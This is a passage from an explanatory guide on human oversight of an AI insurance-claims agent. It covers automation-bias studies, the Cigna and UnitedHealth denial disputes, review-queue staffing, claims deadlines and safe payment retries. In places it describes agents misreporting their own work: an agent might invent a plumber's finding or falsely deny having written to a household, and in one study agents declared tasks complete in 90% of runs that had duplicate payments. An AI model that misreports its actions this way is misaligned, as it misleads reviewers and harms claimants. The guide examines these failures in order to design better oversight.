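Most of the file comes from databases and logs rather than from the agent. If the agent invented a plumber's finding, its account of the claim will probably repeat it. The agent may also wrongly report that it never wrote to the household, and the reviewer might then send a letter that contradicts the one the agent sent.

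The file leaves out the agent's recommendation. Whether and when the reviewer should see it depends on the design of the review.

### What a fluent summary leaves out

Suppose the plumber wrote, "Some old damp behind the skirting by the door. Wall under the window is soaked. Can't say how long without opening it up." The agent might summarise this as "The plumber found long-standing damp behind the skirting, which is consistent with gradual seepage." The summary is accurate about the damp behind the skirting, but it omits the soaked wall and the plumber's doubt. Someone who reads only the summary can't notice either omission.

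*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make a language model's output seem more credible. It also cites Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 analysis of aviation, medicine and military work, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when their mental workload is high. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent text worsens automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

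An insurer could have the agent link each statement in its summary to the source, so that the reviewer can check it. This is worth doing, but links can also make a wrong summary more convincing.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician first answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw a language model's answer with cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

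In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the model in the citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a citation supported it. These numbers are small, and the study didn't randomly assign convincing citations, so the 23 questions may have been harder. Still, an insurer shouldn't assume that a link to the plumber's letter will stop a reviewer from accepting the agent's misreading of it.

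In the published counts, the model was wrong in 92 decisions. The physicians had the right answer in 48 of these before they saw its advice, but in only 31 afterwards. They therefore missed 66% of its errors, compared with the 20% assumed for *q* in the main example of the cost rule. The model alone was right 87.5% of the time, more often than the physicians were with its help.

Trials of diagnosis and treatment decisions have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several in which physicians used language models. In one, a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave a first or a second opinion, but physicians with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone. The paper also describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate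 and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study with the largest effect, a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the study measures how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than how any real product performs.

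Other studies point the same way:

- In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, reported in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below its level without AI. The same review reports that people defer more as checking becomes harder.
- *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when using a leading language model, even when it was wrong.
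- *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after a biased response, and that showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The estimates are too imprecise to tell how large the effect was.

Some studies have found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists worked with and without AI. They adopted a wrong prediction and lost accuracy in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong only 120 times, so about one in ten of its errors misled the pathologists. An insurer should measure how often its reviewers are misled when the agent is wrong, because a low rate across all claims may only mean that the agent is seldom wrong.

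*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, another randomised trial, compared the notes of physicians with and without a chatbot's help. It found no detectable difference, which suggests that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments, though it does not show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

None of these studies tested claims adjusters, so an insurer shouldn't use their percentages as estimates for its own staff. The general pattern probably carries over, since adjusters also judge incomplete evidence under time pressure. But unlike most of the people in these experiments, adjusters can phone the household or send an assessor.

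Adjusters may do worse than pathologists in other ways. A pathologist can look at the slide itself, but an adjuster may have to judge a damaged wall only from documents that the agent requested. Adjusters also seldom learn that they wrongly refused a claim, so they have little chance to discover that they trust the agent too much.

### Four ways to arrange a review

The table compares four designs for the wall claim. It assumes a claims handler's time costs AUD 1 a minute, and the times are illustrative.

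| Design | Cost per claim | Likely benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees the recommendation first | AUD 5 (5 minutes) | Quick, and corrects the reviewer's own slips when the agent is right | Reviewer may adopt the agent's error |
| Reviewer records a judgement first | AUD 40 (40 minutes) | Reveals genuine disagreement with the agent | Reviewer may abandon a correct answer on seeing the recommendation |
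| Two people review independently | AUD 80, more if they disagree | Catches one person's oversight | The same incomplete file can mislead both |
| Reviewer sees only the disputed point | AUD 10 (10 minutes) | A specialist can judge one fact without the agent's account | Misses errors anywhere else in the claim |

Showing the recommendation first makes sense when an error would cost little, as in a random check on a food payment. For a refusal, the AUD 35 saved is small compared with the AUD 3,000 assumed earlier as the cost of a wrongful denial.

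Asking for the reviewer's judgement first doesn't solve the problem by itself. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still gave up correct answers. The main advantage of this order is that the insurer has a record of the first answer and can send any disagreement to a second person, instead of letting the reviewer quietly change the answer.

In the earlier example, 12 of the 60 proposed refusals are wrong. If the reviewers behaved like those physicians, they would initially disagree with about six of the wrong refusals but correct only four after seeing the recommendation. They would also initially disagree with about 13 of the 48 correct refusals. Sending all 19 disputes to a second reviewer would cost AUD 760. If that person resolved them all correctly, the insurer would avoid about two more wrongful refusals, at roughly AUD 380 each. That is much less than AUD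 3,000, so the second review would be worth its cost even with some mistakes.

A second reviewer, like a second model, helps only by catching mistakes that the first one misses. If each reviewer misses half of the wrong refusals, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss a quarter. For the wall claim, spending AUD 300 on an assessor's visit may be better value than spending another AUD 40 on someone to read the same file.

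Showing a reviewer only the disputed point works well for technical questions. The insurer could send a building specialist the photographs and the plumber's letter and ask how old the damp appears, without mentioning the proposed refusal. But the specialist wouldn't notice that the agent had used last year's policy, and this review alone would not have met Florida's proposed requirement for an independent analysis of the facts and policy terms, so the insurer still needs someone to decide the whole claim.

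### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A legal requirement for human review doesn't guarantee that the review is real. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarizes a June 2026 Lancet article in which Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human oversight of medical AI works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as real protection. One reason they give is that clinicians' working constraints prevent them from properly questioning the output. The article doesn't measure how often this happens, but a dispute over the American health insurer Cigna illustrates the concern.

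In 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PxDx, a Cigna system that compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for that diagnosis. According to internal documents and former employees, the system flagged mismatches and Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

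Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said these reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. It did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers. In a statement quoted on PBS NewsHour and carried by OPB, Cigna said automation gives medical directors more time for complex reviews.

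PxDx is a matching system, not an AI agent, but the report shows that an insurer may refuse claims it used to pay when signing off on a denial costs little. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. It had been paying for one nerve test without review. According to an internal presentation, adding the test to the PxDx list would produce over 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, which would have been too little to justify a proper review of each claim. Cigna added the test. In another document, it estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

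Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). According to Courthouse News, he dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

The judge allowed a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests. The plan required a medical director to decide medical necessity, and Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement because doctors control it. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge rejected a reading of the plan that lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

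That ruling interprets the plan but does not establish what Cigna's doctors did, because a court at this stage assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

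### Allegation and finding in the nH Predict case

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long they will need to stay in a nursing facility. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to refuse further care under Medicare Advantage.

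The "90% error rate" often quoted for the tool comes from the complaint, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a commentary critical of insurers. The complaint alleges that appeals overturned about 90% of the denials that patients challenged. But only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, appeals overturned about two in every 1,000 denials, and nobody knows how many of the other 998 were wrong. The commentary also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

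UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says instead that care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to doctors who, according to the memorandum, decide each one individually under Medicare's criteria and without relying on nH Predict. The company says it has about 122 of these doctors and trains them for eight to twelve weeks.

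The court has not decided which account is true. In February 2025, it dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It kept the claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over more evidence, including documents on how nH Predict was developed, how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it, and how the company evaluates, pays and disciplines its coordinators. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves for later whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. It cites a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is relevant evidence, but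 it doesn't show that nH Predict was the cause.

The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026, the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026). The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class certification.

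UnitedHealth says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. The tool can therefore affect when a stay comes up for possible denial. Similarly, a claims agent affects who is refused by choosing which claims to escalate. Insurers should log this kind of influence too. In the storm claim, the reviewer should be able to see why the agent escalated the wall on that day, before the household had sent its photographs.

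### How to tell a review from a signature

**Time per claim** can show that a reviewer decided too quickly to have read the file, but a long review time doesn't prove that the review was good. The insurer can time how long it takes to go through the letter, photographs and policy wording, then calculate the share of refusals made faster than that. This share is more useful than an average, in which a few long reviews can hide many short ones. Reviewers can leave a file open while they do something else, so the software should record which documents they opened.

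The override rate, the share of the agent's proposals that reviewers change, is harder to interpret. With *p* (the agent's error rate) and *q* (the share of errors that reviewers miss) from the cost rule, and *f* for the share of correct proposals that they wrongly change:

override rate = p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × f

The override rate alone does not show what share of the agent's errors reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers change 20 of 1,000 proposed refusals, all correctly, which is an override rate of 2%. If the agent proposed 25 wrong refusals, reviewers caught 80% of them and five remain. If it proposed 100, they caught 20% and 80 remain.

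Insurers can use planted test claims to measure whether reviewers catch errors. The insurer copies closed claims, changes the names and adds a known error, such as AUD 9,000 misread as AUD 900, last year's policy wording, or a finding that the plumber never made. It mixes these into the normal queue and counts how many errors the reviewers catch. Some planted refusals should be correct, because otherwise a reviewer who overturns every refusal would get a perfect score. Code must prevent the test claims from triggering payments or letters. The insurer should tell staff that it uses test claims, but not which ones they are.

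A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The insurer also needs separate results for each type of error, because reviewers who always spot a wrong amount may never check the policy version.

Even a good reviewer may stop objecting if disagreeing with the AI takes more work or carries more risk than agreeing. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who thinks a thyroid nodule is harmless when the AI flags it as highly suspicious. To overrule the AI, the doctor has to document and justify the decision, and risks harming the patient if the AI was right. A claims handler who has to write a page to approve a claim but can refuse it with one click faces similar pressure. The software should require equally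 detailed reasons for approving and refusing.

Performance targets can have the same effect. Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, alleges that review speed affected raises and bonuses, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors. According to a report reposted by PNHP, Cigna also said it does not let its doctors "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation to deny a claim, though the same report describes a monthly spreadsheet that let more than 70 of them compare their case counts. An insurer can check whether reviewers who often disagree with the agent get worse appraisals, and how often managers reverse those reviewers' decisions.

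Training should give reviewers practice in disagreeing with the agent. In the mammogram study, ten correct suggestions came before the wrong ones, and experience reduced but did not eliminate the effect of the wrong ones. A new claims handler who spends the first week approving good proposals may similarly learn to trust the agent. The insurer can include faulty proposals from the first day and show the handler afterwards which document would have exposed each error.

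## Staffing the review queue

Escalating a claim protects the household only if a reviewer can take it in time. An insurer can estimate how many reviewers it needs from three quantities. The arrival rate is the number of claims that reach the queue each day, and the handling time is how long a reviewer works on each one. Utilisation is the share of the reviewers' time that those claims use up:

utilisation = arrival rate × handling time ÷ reviewers' available time

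Suppose an agent handles 1,000 claims a day and escalates 15% of them. Reviewing the 150 escalated claims takes 50 hours at 20 minutes each. Ten reviewers who each work 6.5 productive hours a day provide 65 hours, enough for 195 claims, so utilisation is 77%.

### Why a nearly full team is slow

A manager might see the other 23% as waste and cut two posts. But claims arrive unevenly, and the team needs spare time to catch up after each busy spell. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard queueing formula to people who review AI output. With *u* for utilisation and *v* for how much handling times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average), it becomes:

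average wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × (1 + v) ÷ 2 × handling time ÷ number of reviewers

The table sets *v* to 1, assumes random arrivals and treats the ten reviewers as one fast team.

| Claims escalated per day | Utilisation | u ÷ (1 − u) | Average wait, in working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 77% | 3.3 | 7 minutes |
| 175 | 90% | 8.8 | 18 minutes |
| 185 | 95% | 18.5 | 37 minutes |
| 190 | 97% | 38 | 76 minutes |
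| 194 | 99.5% | 194 | 6.5 hours |

Between the first row and the last, escalations rise by 29% and the wait becomes 58 times as long.

The wait also depends on how much review times vary. If nine claims in ten take 10 minutes and the tenth takes 110, the average review time is still 20 minutes, but the wait is more than three times as long as if every claim took exactly 20. Bartolucci and Vivo note that AI can create such long cases when an error gets past the reviewer and comes back as a complaint. Their results come from a mathematical model, not from an insurer's records, though they name insurance claims as one of its uses.

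### Ten days of storm claims

A storm now brings 5,000 claims a day, and the agent escalates 25% of them because more claims are large or lack evidence. Those 1,250 claims need 417 hours of review, but the team still has 65 hours.

If the reviewers try to see every claim, they have about three minutes for each, which is too little to read the file properly. Rushing may not even save time, because if one decision in ten leads to a complaint that takes three hours to handle, each claim takes 21 minutes on average (3 + 0.1 × 180).

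If reviewers keep to 20 minutes per claim during a storm, they clear 195 claims a day and leave 1,055 unreviewed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for managing the review of AI output, calculates the next backlog as the old backlog plus new work minus capacity. By this formula, 10,550 claims are waiting after ten storm days. When volume returns to normal, the team can clear only 45 more claims a day than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes about 234 working days.

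If reviewers work in order of arrival, no claim waits that long. The last storm claim waits 54 working days (10,550 ÷ 195), or about 76 calendar days. But later claims join the back of the same queue, so a household whose pipe bursts three months later also waits for weeks.

### The deadlines

Australian insurers that adopt the Insurance Council of Australia's *General Insurance Code of Practice* commit to its time limits. A Florida statute, *Insurer's duty to acknowledge communications regarding claims; investigation* (Florida Senate, 2025), sets limits for home insurers. California sets its limits by regulation. A policyholders' law firm quotes the regulation in *Know the Regs to Use the Regs*, on the Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog, and summarises it in *California Claims Handling Requirements*.

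| | Australia | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 10 business days to say what further information it needs | 7 days to acknowledge the claim | 15 days to acknowledge the claim |
| Decision | 10 business days after it has all the information, and within 4 months of the claim | 60 days after notice | 40 days after proof of claim |
| More time | Up to 12 months, for example in a declared extraordinary catastrophe | Up to 30 more days, if the regulator orders it after an emergency | Written reasons for the delay, renewed every 30 days |

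A 76-day wait breaks California's 40-day limit unless the insurer sends written reasons, and Florida's 60-day limit unless the regulator extends it. It meets Australia's four-month limit but not its ten-business-day limit for claims with complete files. If California's deadline runs from the day a claim joins the queue, new claims would keep missing it for about five months, until the backlog fell to around 5,500.

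California has also made delay more expensive through SB 876, which became law on 27 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's bill tracker (*SB 876*, 2026). Before the governor signed it, the California Department of Insurance (2026) said the bill would double penalties for breaking claims-settlement laws during a declared emergency and make insurers pay restitution directly to policyholders. The higher penalties therefore apply when an insurer is most likely to miss its deadlines.

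### More reviewers, a better order or money in the meantime

Reviewing all 1,250 claims a day properly would take 65 reviewers, 55 more than the insurer has. At AUD 1 a minute, the extra 55 would cost AUD 21,450 a day, or AUD 214,500 over the ten days. Alternatively, 16 extra reviewers could clear the backlog in about 30 working days after the storm, for AUD 187,200. Waiting saves little because reviewers still have to do almost all of the work.

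Recruiting adjusters is hard because every insurer in the area wants them at the same time. Florida requires adjusters to give their name and licence number when they write to a policyholder about a claim, so an insurer can't simply use call centre staff for that work. Changing adjusters also harms claimants. Coverager's *California’s SB 876 Starts a Five-Day Clock on Every Adjuster Reassignment* reports that survivors of the January 2025 Los Angeles fires described weeks of silence and adjusters who were replaced without explanation. California's SB 876 requires a primary adjuster for each emergency claim, and a status report within five business days if another adjuster takes over. Insurers could instead have temporary reviewers decide the escalated questions while each household keeps the same contact.

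The bill would also require insurers to plan for this. Their disaster response plans would cover adjuster training, deployment and staffing, according to the California Assembly Insurance Committee. Under the version announced in the California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner Lara and Senator Padilla announce Disaster Recovery Reform Act* (2026), the department would review the plans before any emergency. It would be sensible for insurers to include the queue calculation above.

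**Ordering the queue** costs almost nothing but adds no capacity. *Flow-by-Flow* has reviewers take submissions in the order they arrive, which is easy to defend but can leave a household with an uninhabitable home waiting behind thousands of less urgent claims. Sorting only by deadline fails in an overload, because reviewers spend each day on claims that are nearly late while the rest become late too. The insurer could put health and safety claims first, then sort by nearest deadline, and reserve perhaps a fifth of each day for the oldest claims so that low-priority ones don't wait forever.

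Reducing an agent's intake helps if the work removed can wait. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load per reviewer. When arrivals exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. An insurer could pause an agent that searches closed claims for money to recover from third parties. But if it takes new storm claims away from an agent, people have to handle them from the beginning. If that takes 40 minutes a claim, withdrawing 1,000 claims a day adds 667 hours of daily work for a team that has 65 hours available.

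**Interim payments** reduce the harm of waiting but don't shorten the queue. Under the current Australian code, a household in urgent financial need because of the storm can have its claim fast-tracked, receive an advance within five business days of showing the need, or both. In California, the insurer must pay any undisputed part of a claim within 30 days.

ProgramBusiness' *Legislative Update* reports that insurers had fully or partly paid 94% of 42,121 claims from the Los Angeles fires, and that officials partly credit laws requiring advance payments for this pace. The 94% counts a household with a small advance the same as one with a full settlement. Coverager cites a survey by the nonprofit Department of Angels in which seven in ten survivors had still not returned home nearly a year after the fires, with claim delays a primary obstacle.

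Suppose the insurer advances AUD 500 to each of the 10,550 waiting households. If 5% of them turn out not to be covered and the insurer recovers half of what it paid them, it loses about AUD 132,000. The payment test given earlier would block these advances because it accepts only payment in full, so they need their own rule and daily cap. The letter must also say that the claim remains open, and Florida prescribes the wording for this.

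### Loosening the threshold in a surge

The cheapest way to shorten the queue is to escalate fewer claims. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, give a respectable argument for it. A review costs the reviewer's time, but it also delays everyone behind it in the queue. If *d* is the cost of that delay, the cost rule becomes:

escalate when p > (r + d) ÷ ((1 − q) × L)

In the earlier food example, a review cost AUD 12 and the threshold was 3.75%. If each extra claim in the queue also costs AUD 20 in delay, the threshold rises to 10% (32 ÷ 320). Wang and Rachev prove that the best threshold in their model rises with the backlog. They also prove that it falls when the AI becomes less reliable, provided the added risk of error outweighs the added congestion.

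A storm can lengthen the review queue and also bring claims unlike those on which the insurer tested the agent, such as claims involving houses of a different construction, repair prices that have doubled, or incomplete outage records from a network operator. Suppose the insurer has loosened its escalation rule because the queue is long, and the agent scores a food payment as 8% likely to be wrong when the true figure in these conditions is 16%. The agent pays the claim, although the same rule would have sent it to a person if the score had been correct. An insurer that adjusts the rule for the queue but not for the agent's reliability therefore removes human review from some claims when errors are twice as likely as the agent estimates.

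Reviewers may raise the threshold for review themselves, even if the official one stays the same. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, when the queue is congested, it is rational for reviewers to leave more AI output unchecked and to spend less time on what they do check.

Before loosening the threshold, the insurer could use 40 of its 195 daily reviews to check a random sample of the claims that the new threshold would release. If the agent's scores imply that 5% are wrong, the sample should contain about two errors. Eight would be strong evidence that the scores are no longer accurate. The sample takes a fifth of the team's capacity on its worst days, which is a lot, but without it the insurer can't tell how many errors the looser threshold would let through.

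Adjusting the threshold doesn't help with claims that a person must always review, such as proposed refusals. If the agent proposes to refuse 6% of claims, as in the earlier example, the storm produces 300 proposed refusals a day, but the team can review only 195. Wang and Rachev call this limit the capacity boundary. Beyond it, the insurer must add people, reduce demand, or accept either unsafe decisions or a growing queue.

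In a simulation of a content moderation team, a fixed threshold led to severe errors in 40.85% of cases, compared with 4.65% when the threshold adjusted to the queue and 2.54% when it also adjusted to the model's reliability. These figures deserve little weight because the simulation assumes perfect reviewers and gives five reviewers, each handling 1.2 tasks a minute, a combined capacity of 7.5 instead of 6.

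### As a deadline approaches

For a home claim in Florida, the protocol might work like this:

1. On day 30, code moves the claim up the queue and checks that the file is complete.
2. After day 40, the agent may not ask for more documents. In Florida, an unanswered request pauses the clock only if the insurer sent it at least 15 days before the deadline.
3. On day 50, a named manager receives the claim and must assign a reviewer that day.
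4. By day 55, the reviewer decides, pays whatever is not in dispute and gives written reasons. If a decision is impossible, the manager tells the household why, when to expect one and how to complain.

The last step doesn't extend Florida's deadline. If the insurer pays late, it owes interest from the day it received notice of the claim.

Code should never refuse a claim because time has run out. If 80% of the 10,550 waiting claims are valid, refusing them all automatically would wrongly reject 8,440 households, and the insurer would profit from having too few reviewers. Leaving a claim unanswered is little better, because the household has no decision to appeal and doesn't know whether to pay for the repairs itself.

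The Insurance Council of Australia's *Update on the Redrafted General Insurance Code of Practice* proposes the opposite default. Australian insurers would automatically accept home and motor claims after 12 months without a decision, if the delay was within their control. The council submitted the redrafted code to the financial regulator, ASIC, on 22 October 2026, and the current code stays in force for now.

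The value of the promise of automatic acceptance will depend on its exceptions. The Insurance Council of Australia's consultation draft, *Redrafted General Insurance Code of Practice* (2026), lists exceptions including an expert's late report, reasonable suspicion of fraud, and a complaint that affects the insurer's ability to decide. A senior employee would review the progress of an excepted claim and report within 20 business days. The Consumer Action Law Centre (2026) listed automatic acceptance "in practice" among the reforms that the draft had addressed insufficiently or not at all. An insurer would find it hard to argue that a shortage of reviewers is outside its control, but the draft's list of examples is open-ended.

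Twelve months is too long to leave a wall damp, so an insurer could adopt its own faster version and pay small claims in full at the legal deadline if it caused the delay and sees no sign of fraud. For the AUD 9,000 wall, an interim payment and a manager's decision are safer, because automatically paying that much would reward anyone whose weak claim was too complicated to decide by the deadline.

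### Keeping people who can do the work

If each claim took 40 minutes before the agent was introduced, an insurer needed 103 adjusters to handle 1,000 claims a day. That team could have supplied the 65 reviewers needed during the storm. An insurer that has since cut the team to ten saves money on ordinary days but no longer has that reserve.

Replacing those people may be difficult. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *3 Ways AI Agents Are Changing Claims*, Leander Peter cites US labour statistics suggesting that the insurance industry will lose nearly 400,000 workers through attrition. He gives no period for the figure, which covers the whole industry, not only adjusters. Peter co-founded a company that sells AI claims agents, and he presents them as the remedy. If the shortage is real, insurers also have a reason to keep trained adjusters, because an insurer that lets them go may not find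 others after a storm.

Loss of skill is harder to measure. New adjusters can learn on simple claims, such as spoiled food and broken windows, before they judge harder ones, such as a damp wall. If the agent takes all the simple claims, beginners start with the disputed ones, and experienced staff see few ordinary claims to compare them with. This is an inference from how people learn the job, not a measured effect. The claims left for staff are also harder on average, so the 20-minute handling time may rise even if nobody's skill declines.

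One remedy is a reserve of trained staff who normally work elsewhere in the company and review claims one day a month. The insurer will also need these people if it ever has to switch the agent off. Fifty-five people would cost AUD 21,450 a month and review about 1,070 claims. If they decide randomly chosen claims from the original documents, without seeing the agent's proposal, they stay in practice and the insurer can measure the agent's errors. They need current licences and system access, and the insurer should call them in for a full-day rehearsal before the storm season.

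## Stopping, undoing and continuing without the agent

If an insurer switches its agent off during the working day, some claims will be half finished. Before staff can take them over, they have to find out what the agent has already done, which may not be in the agent's own records.

### A payment that times out

Suppose the agent has approved the AUD 400 for spoiled food and orders the payment, but the connection drops before a reply arrives. The order may never have reached the bank, the bank may have paid but the confirmation was lost, or the order may be in a queue at the bank and go through in an hour. The table shows what the household receives in each case if the agent sends the order again or gives up.

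| What happened to the order | Agent sends it again | Agent sends it again with the same request key | Agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost on the way | AUD 400 | AUD 400 | Nothing |
| Paid, but the confirmation was lost | AUD 800 | AUD 400 | AUD 400 |
| Still in the queue | AUD 800 | AUD 400 | AUD 400 |

Looking up the payment before trying again prevents a duplicate if the money has gone and the record shows it. But *RetryBench* (2026) points out that an empty search result can mean that the action failed, that it is still pending, or that it is complete but not yet visible. The payment test given earlier has this weakness, because its condition "no earlier payment exists for this loss" is true while the original order waits in the queue.

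Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking alone cannot solve the problem. When a payment order times out, the agent cannot tell whether the order was lost or will sit in a queue for two hours, because neither case shows a payment on record until the queued order goes through. If the order was lost, the household gets its money only if the agent sends another. But an agent that always does this within an hour will also send a second order while the original is still queued, and pay twice. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest time an order can spend in the queue, and few services publish that limit. If the limit is two hours and payments take ten minutes to appear in the records, the agent can safely check after 130 minutes.

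A request key, which programmers call an idempotency key, is a unique label attached to a payment order. The payment system carries out an order with a given key once and answers any repeat with the original result, so the agent can resend the order without first finding out what happened to it.

Li measured how much keys help in 25,930 runs with nine recent models, using simulated services for billing, email and similar work. None of the tasks involved insurance claims. When only the confirmation had been lost, agents built on the leading models almost always checked before trying again, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. That rate rose to 56% when the original request was still on its way. Across all the faults, letting every action accept a key cut the share of runs with a duplicate from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had either left the key off its first attempt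 or changed it when it tried again.

Ordinary code, not the model, should therefore create and attach the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time period. For claims, this method can give the same payment two different keys. If the time period changes at noon, an order sent at 11:59 and repeated at 12:01 gets a different key the second time. The key also changes if another agent takes over the claim or the model rewords the payment note. A safer key combines the claim number, the item and a payment number, such as "claim 1042, food, payment 1". Only code that has recorded a new decision, such as a top-up, should be able to issue "payment 2".

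Payment systems also forget keys. The business tools in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) remember them for 24 hours by default. Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, calculates how late a repeated order can arrive after a breakdown. Simplified, the formula is:

longest delay = time since the last saved state + outage + restart + time to clear the backlog

In Sharma's example, the software saves its state every minute, stays down for 45 minutes and takes 30 seconds to restart. Clearing the backlog takes as long as the outage and restart combined. The longest delay is about 92 minutes, well within the key's 24-hour lifetime. With the same settings, an outage of more than about 12 hours would make the longest delay exceed that lifetime. If the agent fails on Friday evening and somebody restarts it on Monday morning, it could pay Friday's claims again.

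Sharma confirmed the effect by killing and restarting real software connected to a simulated payment provider. The second charge no longer occurred when the provider kept its keys permanently. The faults are easy to miss in testing. In a set of artificial payment systems, a simulated outage of five minutes revealed only 15% of them, and it took 12 hours to reveal them all. An insurer can guard against this by keeping its own permanent list of keys and refusing to resend any order older than, say, 20 hours. A person then asks the bank what happened to the older order.

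Retries need a limit even when they are safe. The code might resend the order after one minute and again after ten, then pass the claim to a person. If the payment system doesn't accept keys, the code shouldn't resend the order at all. The insurer should also check whether software between the agent and the bank repeats failed requests on its own. In Li's tests, such hidden retries cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

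The person who takes over needs the original key too. If a claims handler pays the AUD 400 through a different screen with a new key, the queued order can still go through an hour later and pay the same amount again. Nobody should rely on the agent to report the duplicate. Agents in Li's study declared the task complete in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so the bank's records are better evidence.

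### Restarting a claim, and undoing one

The software can save a checkpoint after each step, recording everything the agent has found and done so far, so that it doesn't have to start again after a breakdown. If it fails while reading the plumber's letter, it resumes from the last checkpoint and harmlessly reads the letter again. But if it fails after ordering a payment and before saving the next checkpoint, it orders the payment again when it resumes. *Agent libOS* (2026), which reviews systems for saving and replaying work, concludes that a local record alone can't protect actions in the outside world.

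The code should therefore record the order and its key before sending anything, and record the result afterwards. On restart, it looks for orders with no result and resends them under their old keys. It must not have the model recalculate the payment, because the model may produce a different amount or sequence the second time.

Some completed steps turn out to be wrong. Databases can cancel a short transaction as though it had never happened, but a claim lasts for weeks and involves banks, assessors and letters. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for long transactions in 1987. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a saga as splitting the work into small transactions, each paired with a compensating action that can undo its effects.

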